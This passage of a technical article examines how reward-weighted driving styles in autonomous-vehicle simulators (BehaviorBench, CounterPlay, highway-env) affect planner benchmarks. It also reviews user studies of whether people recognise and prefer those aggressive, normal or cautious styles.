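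The researchers also used each style to drive all the cars in a scene and compared the result with recorded human traffic. In the scenes with the most interaction, the aggressive and normal drivers both scored 0.675 for overall realism, and the cautious driver scored 0.646. The aggressive driver stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 7.3 metres, against 9.5 for the normal driver and 9.8 for the cautious one. Its acceleration also matched the recordings best. The label "aggressive" is therefore relative to the other two settings, and in some respects the aggressive driver is closer to ordinary human driving than the normal one.

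In individual scenes, too, some cars don't behave as their labels suggest. One normal car doesn't complete a left turn, and one aggressive car drives in the wrong lane. Such errors matter less in simulated traffic than in a planner, since real drivers make mistakes too. But when a tester reports that a planner "handles normal drivers", those drivers include some who can't complete a turn.

### Why cautious traffic is harder

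BehaviorBench includes two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. One is a random sample, and the other, *Interactive1k*, contains the scenes with the highest scores for crossing paths, close calls, crowded roads and similar difficulties. In each scene, the planner controls one car. The planner scores zero if the car fails to reach its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of comfort (0.2), lane direction (0.5) and lane centring (0.3).

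All five planners in the benchmark scored highest in aggressive traffic, followed by normal and then cautious traffic, in both sets of scenes. For example, PDM, a rule-based planner, reached its goal in 35% of the interactive scenes with aggressive traffic but only 17% with cautious traffic. PDM can't change lanes, so it gets stuck behind cars that keep giving way.

The simulator probably adds to the effect. It removes a car as soon as it reaches its goal, crashes or leaves the road. Aggressive cars reach their goals more often, which leaves the road emptier for the planner. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem with removing cars at their goals, because the scene gets progressively easier. Cautious cars must also slow to 18 km/h before the simulator removes them at their goals, and they may block the road as they do.

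Given this ranking, a tester can't assume that adding more aggressive cars makes this benchmark more demanding. The ranking doesn't show that timid drivers are harder to share a road with in general.

### Safe among its own copies

One of the five planners learned entirely by self-play, with fixed weights instead of reward conditioning. Its reward adds 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.5 for leaving the road, and subtracts 0.5 plus a tenth of the speed in m/s for a collision. Training lasted 10¹¹ steps, about 317 years of driving, and took roughly 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

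The table shows the percentage rate at which each planner caused collisions in the interactive scenes, with different kinds of traffic. SMART is the imitation model trained on recorded driving. The hybrid uses PDM until none of PDM's 15 proposed paths is acceptable, then chooses among the self-play network's eight most probable actions by looking one second ahead.

| Traffic | Self-play | SMART | PDM | Hybrid |
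|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixture of the three styles | 3.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 14.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Recorded human paths | 21.2 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 14.6 |

The self-play planner reached its goal in 97% of scenes and caused a collision in 0.5% when it drove among copies of itself. It caused eight times as many collisions with IDM traffic, and more than 40 times as many with recorded traffic. Recorded cars can't react to the planner, so they are a harsh test. IDM cars react, but only to the vehicle ahead. Copies of the planner can also slow down or swerve for a car coming from the side, so some of the planner's apparent safety came from other cars avoiding it.

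The researchers tested the planner at intervals during the 10¹¹ training steps. Its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero among copies of itself and about ten times as high in IDM traffic. More training didn't close this gap or bring steady improvement.

The gap was even larger when they repeated the test with the reward modelled on Gigaflow's, which has a collision weight of 3 instead of 0.5. A higher weight doesn't necessarily produce a safer driver, because the penalty can only teach a driver to avoid collisions that happen in training. Once the copies hardly ever hit each other, increasing the penalty has little effect. The driver also gets no practice with cars that behave differently.

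*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* concludes that self-play drivers overfit to their training partners. The table supports this, but overfitting cannot explain the whole gap. SMART never trained with the self-play planner, yet it caused four times as many collisions with IDM traffic as with copies of that planner, and PDM caused nearly twice as many. The copies must therefore be easier for other planners to drive among too, perhaps because they quickly reach their goals and disappear. The self-play planner still had the largest increase, eightfold, so some of it probably comes from training with itself.

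The low collision rate in aggressive traffic fits the same explanation. The self-play planner isn't labelled as aggressive, but its weights resemble those of the aggressive driver. Its collision weight is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the aggressive driver, neither has a comfort penalty, and the lane terms are zero for one and tiny for the other. The planner learned among fast, abrupt drivers and does well with them, but it causes over six times as many collisions among cautious ones. A driving style that a planner learns among its own copies may therefore not remain safe among drivers with a different style.

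The benchmark's hybrid planner reduced the problem without solving it. It scored highest with nearly every kind of traffic and caused collisions in only 0.5% of interactive scenes with IDM cars, but in 14.6% with recorded traffic. PDM caused fewer collisions with recorded traffic, partly because it attempted less, reaching its goal in only 21% of those scenes.

That restraint works well in routine driving. On nuPlan's standard test scenes, PDM, the rule-based planner, scored 92.1, while a self-play planner trained on nuPlan's maps scored 67.2. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes, they were about equal, with PDM at 41.7 and the self-play planner at 42.1. PDM looks far better on the standard scenes alone because they seldom require it to negotiate with other road users.

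### Human-like traffic and the ranking of planners

Chang and colleagues used traffic that drives as much like people as possible, rather than traffic with labelled styles. They trained the cars by self-play, with a reward for reaching the goal and equal penalties of 0.75 for colliding and leaving the road. As in the half-hour experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, an extra penalty keeps the policy close to a model that imitates human driving. With this extra penalty, the researchers could drop the goal reward without making the driving less realistic.

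They used this traffic to test 38 planners: 18 that had learned by self-play, ten based on IDM and ten that sample possible paths and choose among them. Each planner drove in recorded traffic, in traffic controlled by CAT-K (a large imitation model), and among the new self-play cars. The researchers then measured how closely the scores from the three tests agreed.

The planners' scores in the new traffic correlated less with their scores in recorded traffic than CAT-K's did, especially for collisions. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of more realistic testing, because their cars react to the planner and the recorded cars don't. In their examples, the cars avoid a collision when a driver reasonably could. But the correlation would also be lower if the traffic behaved strangely, so it can't show on its own which test ranks the planners correctly. The published correlations also pool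 all 38 planners, so they don't show how the self-play policies fared compared with the others.

The cars' realism score of 0.741 is better evidence that they are suitable as traffic. It is higher than ordinary self-play's 0.710 but lower than CAT-K's 0.766. The cars are also practical because the simulator can run about 212 scenes a second with them, compared with 22.5 with the imitation model.

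### Retrying a failure in another style

Labelled styles can also help improve the planner itself. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) began with a driver trained for 10¹¹ steps with BehaviorBench's reward-conditioning recipe. With the normal weights, it completed 68% of the interactive scenes without leaving the road or colliding. Most of its failures were timeouts, in which it kept waiting for a gap until the nine-second scene ended. It caused a collision in under 4%.

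More practice would mostly repeat the same hesitation, so CounterPlay goes back to an earlier moment and tries another style:

1. After a failure in training, the method looks at saved moments from the half-second to six seconds before it. The network estimates its future reward at each of them. CounterPlay picks the latest moment at which this estimate was still at least halfway between its highest value and its value at the failure.
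2. From there, the simulator replays the scene with the original weights and with five alternatives: cautious, normal, aggressive and the two midpoints between them. The goal, the deadline and the rules for arrival stay the same.
3. A retry counts only if the car completes its task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident. It must also do better than the replay with the original weights.
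4. The simulator runs the best retry again with new random choices, to check that it didn't succeed by luck.
5. Training then teaches the network to act as it did in the successful retry, but with the normal weights as its input.

The search found an acceptable retry from 41% of the restart points. Of these retries, 88% succeeded again in the check, so about 36% of searches ended in a confirmed recovery. That 36% slightly overstates how often a change of style alone avoided the failure, because the replay with the original weights sometimes also succeeds, and a retry can still succeed by arriving earlier.

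Repeating the whole procedure with retries that keep the original style gives a better comparison. Post-training then raised the Interactive1k score only from 58.5 to 59.8, compared with 66.6 when the style could change. Ordinary self-play for the same number of additional steps, 1% of the original training, gave a score of 58.7.

Most of the improvement came from scenes in which the original driver had timed out. CounterPlay's driver completed 46% of these, while the driver with more ordinary training completed 5%. Of the scenes the original had completed, CounterPlay's driver failed about 5% and the other driver about 4%.

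The improvement seems to come mainly from the aggressive retries. When Wei and colleagues allowed only aggressive retries, the score was 65.8, almost as high as with all five styles. With only cautious retries, it was 57.0, lower than before the post-training.

A user could also have made the original driver bolder without further training by entering the aggressive weights. The next table compares this approach with CounterPlay. Scores are averages over eight kinds of traffic, and percentages are at-fault collision rates. "Halfway" is the midpoint between the normal and aggressive weights.

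| Driver | Normal weights | Halfway | Aggressive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 (3.75%) | 64.2 (4.03%) | 69.9 (4.38%) |
| More self-play | 58.7 (2.17%) | 64.7 (2.75%) | 69.5 (3.12%) |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 (2.57%) | 73.6 (1.79%) | 73.6 (1.92%) |

Switching the original driver to the aggressive weights raised its score by 11 points, more than the 8 points gained by using CounterPlay with the normal weights. The at-fault collision rate rose by only about a sixth, even though the collision weight was 15 times smaller. Much of CounterPlay's improvement in score therefore comes from correcting a "normal" setting that was too timid for the benchmark. This does not explain its improvement in safety, since the original driver had more collisions than CounterPlay at every setting.

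With the normal weights, though, ordinary self-play reduced at-fault collisions slightly more than CounterPlay did. At the other two settings, CounterPlay had the highest scores and the fewest collisions.

CounterPlay also changes what the labels mean. Before post-training, the aggressive setting caused more collisions than the normal one. Afterwards it caused fewer, by 0.65 percentage points, which is more than the standard deviation across the three training runs at either setting. The user enters the same weights as before, but the driving now also reflects the recoveries that the network learned to imitate. "Normal" or "aggressive" traffic from this network would therefore behave differently from the traffic in the original benchmark.

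Wei and colleagues checked for harm to other vehicles when they selected retries, but they did not measure it in the traffic around the finished driver. The at-fault rate doesn't fully cover such harm, because it stays the same when a bolder car forces another driver off the road without touching anyone.

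## Whether people recognise and want the intended style

The researchers who labelled these simulated drivers knew the weights, but passengers and the inspectors who decide whether to approve a car see only how it drives. They may not recognise the style the designer intended, and passengers who do recognise it may not want it. Researchers have tested both recognition and preference with human participants, mostly in small studies using simulators or video clips.

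### The default reward in highway-env

Some of this work uses highway-env, an open-source simulator in which a learned driver shares a multi-lane road with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. By default, the driver makes one decision a second for 40 seconds, and a collision ends the drive. Farama's *Highway*, a page of the simulator's documentation, gives the default weights:

- −1 for a collision
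- +0.4 for speed, rising from nothing at 20 m/s to the full amount at 30 m/s
- +0.1 for the right-hand lane, with partial credit for the middle lanes
- 0 for changing lanes.

The reward formula is deliberately short. Farama's *Rewards* explains that a driver should learn to keep its distance because the car ahead might brake, without needing a separate reward for it.

The simulator then rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. Shifting all rewards by a constant can change the best policy when a collision ends the drive, as in the overtaking example, and negative rewards are forbidden on the same page for that reason. The rescaling is nevertheless justified there on the grounds that such a shift doesn't change the best policy.

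Switching off the rescaling produces a much more reckless driver from the same weights. For example, a car in the right-hand lane with 20 steps left can stay at 20 m/s or go at 30 m/s and risk an immediate crash. On the raw weights, staying slow gives a total reward of 2, going fast gives 10 and crashing gives −0.5, so going fast has the higher expected reward as long as the crash probability is below 76%. After rescaling, the rewards are 14.7, 20 and 0.3, and the threshold falls to 27%.

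The lane-change weight is also misleading. It appears in the settings of Farama's published code but not in the reward sum, so changing it has no effect.

### Guessing a driver's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four drivers in highway-env with a reward that did include lane changes:

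| Driver | Lane change | Speed | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A collision subtracted 3 points and ended the drive. The researchers recruited 164 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 127 after screening out careless answers. Participants saw eight scenes of each driver. For each pair of features, they said which one the driver cared about more, or that it cared about both equally.

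Two groups watched short videos, either of randomly chosen moments or of moments when the choice of action mattered most by the network's estimates. The other two groups saw still images of the same moments with bar charts, a method called *reward decomposition*. The bars show how much future reward the network predicts each feature will bring after each possible action. The network picks the action with the highest total.

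Both groups with bars identified significantly more priorities than either video group (p between 0.014 and 0.018). Choosing important moments made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues show the overall success rates only in a chart, but they give figures for one difficult case, the Fast and Furious driver, whose weights for speed and lane changes are fairly close:

| What participants saw | Success rate | 95% interval |
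|---|---|---|
| Videos, random moments | 18% | 3–33% |
| Videos, important moments | 26% | 10–42% |
| Images with bars, random moments | 44% | 34–54% |
| Images with bars, important moments | 55% | 41–69% |

Guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so the people who watched videos did no better than chance. They were also just as confident as the people who saw bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that important moments helped when combined with bars, but the intervals for the last two groups overlap a lot.

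The groups that did best never saw the car move, so the experiment shows that people can read a chart of the driver's predictions. This is useful to an inspector with access to a network built this way, but not to a passenger.

### Why the videos misled people

The viewers may have described the driving correctly and still given the wrong answer, because the expected answers follow the order of the weights and a car can often earn two rewards at once. If the speed term rewards being fast, as in the default formula, the Fast and Furious car can reach top speed and then change lanes at every opportunity, earning 8 + 5 points each time. A viewer who sees this constant weaving could reasonably conclude that changing lanes is the car's main priority.

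The Good Citizen may not drive as its name suggests either. With four lanes and the default partial credit, staying in the right-hand lane earns 8 points a step, ignoring speed. Moving one lane left earns 3 points for the lane change and 5.3 for the new lane, and moving back earns 3 + 8, so weaving between the two lanes averages 9.7. If only the rightmost lane counts, weaving averages 7 and staying put is better. Whether the name fits therefore depends on whether the lane feature gives partial credit, which isn't in the table of weights.

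Septon and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in a second experiment, with the video game Pac-Man. A network with equal weights concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze has so many of them, although each is worth little. For that game, they worked out the correct answers from each network's predictions and actions instead of its weights.

Important moments did help people who watched videos of Pac-Man. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of moments to matter. Another reason could be how they chose the moments. For Pac-Man, they used the gap between the best and second-best actions. On the highway, they looked for the largest gap between the best and worst actions, and the worst action is often a crash. All four drivers would try to avoid a crash, so viewers may learn little from these scenes about how the drivers differ.

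In a follow-up, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) forced a highway driver to take its second-best action and let it continue for seven more steps, so that participants could compare this path with the one the driver had chosen. In two user studies, people understood the driver's preferences better when they saw both the alternative path and the reward bars than when they saw only one. An inspector could use this method in a simulator, where the same moment can be replayed, but not on a real road.

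These comparisons don't cover how much weight a driver gives to avoiding collisions, and all four drivers in the 2022 study had the same collision penalty. Video would also be a poor way to judge this, because a car that crashes on one drive in a hundred will probably look fine in eight short clips.

### When viewers know the label

Newer studies report more favourable results, partly because the question they test is easier. *Drive My Way* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into driving. Evaluators watched short clips of the same situation driven under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and judged whether each clip matched the intended style. They rated the model above the SimLingo baseline. They noticed higher speeds, shorter following distances and more decisive acceleration when the instructions were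 aggressive.

These evaluators knew which style they were supposed to see. Someone who is told that a clip shows aggressive driving will look for signs of it, so the result shows that the driving is compatible with the label, but not that people would have chosen that label themselves.

People form opinions about style without labels, but their opinions differ. Abrupt changes of speed, for example, can look indecisive to one person and aggressive to another. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants shared a simulated road with automated and human-driven cars. One complained that the green automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the green and grey automated cars "aggressive, reckless".

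The participants' own driving varied too. Of the 13 who described how they reacted, seven said they had been more cautious and five said they had taken the initiative. The same automated car may therefore seem assertive or hesitant depending on whether the other driver gives way.

### Driving and being driven

People can recognise a driving style without wanting it. An obvious way to personalise a car is to estimate the weights behind its owner's driving, as Abbeel and Ng's method does, and give the car the same weights. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether people would like a car that drives as they do (*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, 2018).

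They recruited 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. Each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. At a later session, the same people sat as passengers in four automated cars, which repeated parts of the route:

- one drove as they had driven themselves
- one drove as another participant had driven
- one drove aggressively
- one drove defensively.

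The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the steering wobble, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy braking.

Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each style was by combining measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of four tasks.

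Yet participants thought they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80–93% preferred the car they considered most like themselves, and the defensiveness scores of the style they preferred and the style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between the style they thought was their own and their actual style was only 0.40. Depending on the task, 46–67% failed to identify their own driving, which is still better than guessing among four cars, so they had some idea of how they drove.

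Copying a user's weights may not produce the style they want, because even a perfect estimate would describe how they drive, which is not necessarily how they want to be driven. Asking them whether the car drives like them doesn't solve this problem, because people tend to say it does when they like its driving.

Preferences depended on the situation, so making every car a little more defensive than its owner wouldn't work either. The shift towards defensive driving was statistically significant on only two tasks: a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn after a red light. On another lane-changing task, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One person said their own car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

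The evidence is weak, though. The significance test treats each person's choices on different tasks as independent, so the 15 participants count as a larger sample. Participants could choose only among the four styles on offer, so the experiment doesn't show which style they would have liked best. They also couldn't feel the car accelerate or brake, which strongly affects a passenger's comfort.

Later research hasn't settled the question. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies that argue for a style resembling the driver's own and two that found all drivers prefer a more defensive one. It also criticises earlier work on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for usually checking how closely the system copies its owner's manual driving and not whether the owner is satisfied. A system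 could copy that driving perfectly and still follow too closely for its owner's taste. The paper favours learning from what drivers do while the system is in control.

Users could also choose a named style instead of demonstrating one. *PersonaDrive* (2026) collected examples for this purpose from 15 licensed, non-professional drivers, who drove the same CARLA routes under instructions ranging from conservative to aggressive. Their average speed, excluding time stopped, was 90% higher under the aggressive instructions than under the conservative ones.

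The labels evidently meant something to these drivers, at least in terms of speed. But they were acting out a style under supervision, in a simulator where a crash has no consequences. Their driving shows what people do when asked to drive aggressively, which may differ from how aggressive drivers behave and from what a passenger who selects "aggressive" wants.

### Training on people's judgements

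People who can't demonstrate the style they want can still compare examples of driving, as the experts did for the Gran Turismo cars. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used such comparisons to train a conservative and an aggressive driver.

Training began with an ordinary weighted reward of −10 for a collision, −1 for a lane change and up to 1 point a step for speed. The car trained on this reward produced 6,000 sets of clips. People who preferred conservative or aggressive driving then chose the clips they liked better, and could skip a comparison when they had no clear preference. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions replaced the original reward for the rest of the training.

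The labels suggested a simple way to tell the styles apart. In over 85% of cases, the aggressive raters preferred a lane change less than 40 metres behind the car ahead. In over 90%, the conservative raters preferred one at a greater distance. The researchers ran each finished model 1,000 times in two scenes and compared its lane changes with those of the original car:

| Scene | Aggressive: changes within 40 m | Conservative: changes beyond 40 m |
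|---|---|---|
| Parked car blocking the lane | +49.1% | +6.7% |
| Slower moving traffic | +27.4% | +35.5% |

The aggressive car stayed in its lane longer and pulled out close to the vehicle ahead, while the conservative car moved over earlier. This fits the labels if aggressive driving means accepting small distances. But a late lane change can also come from hesitation or inattention, and an impatient driver might pull out early to avoid slowing down.

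Distance alone doesn't show how risky the manoeuvre is, either. A car doing 70 km/h reaches a parked car 40 metres ahead in about two seconds, so a change at that distance is rather late. At 80 km/h behind a car doing 72, it takes 18 seconds to close the same gap, so the change is unhurried.

The measure also excludes the drivers behind. Cutting in front of someone is one of the clearest signs of aggression on real roads, but the network's input describes individual vehicles only when they are ahead. In the moving-traffic scene, the other cars were always slower than the trained car, so the trained car had little chance to cut anyone off.

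The 40-metre threshold comes from the same labels that trained the cars, so the test shows only that the cars learned the raters' preference about distance. Wang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the finished cars, so the test doesn't show whether a passenger would recognise or like either style.

Replacing the whole reward also removed the explicit collision penalty. The raters tended to skip clips with abnormal lane changes or possible collisions, so the new reward's training data had few examples showing that crashing is bad. Some protection remained because the researchers froze most of the original network and used the Intelligent Driver Model to prevent collisions with the car ahead. They give no collision rates for the finished models, so it is unclear whether this was enough.
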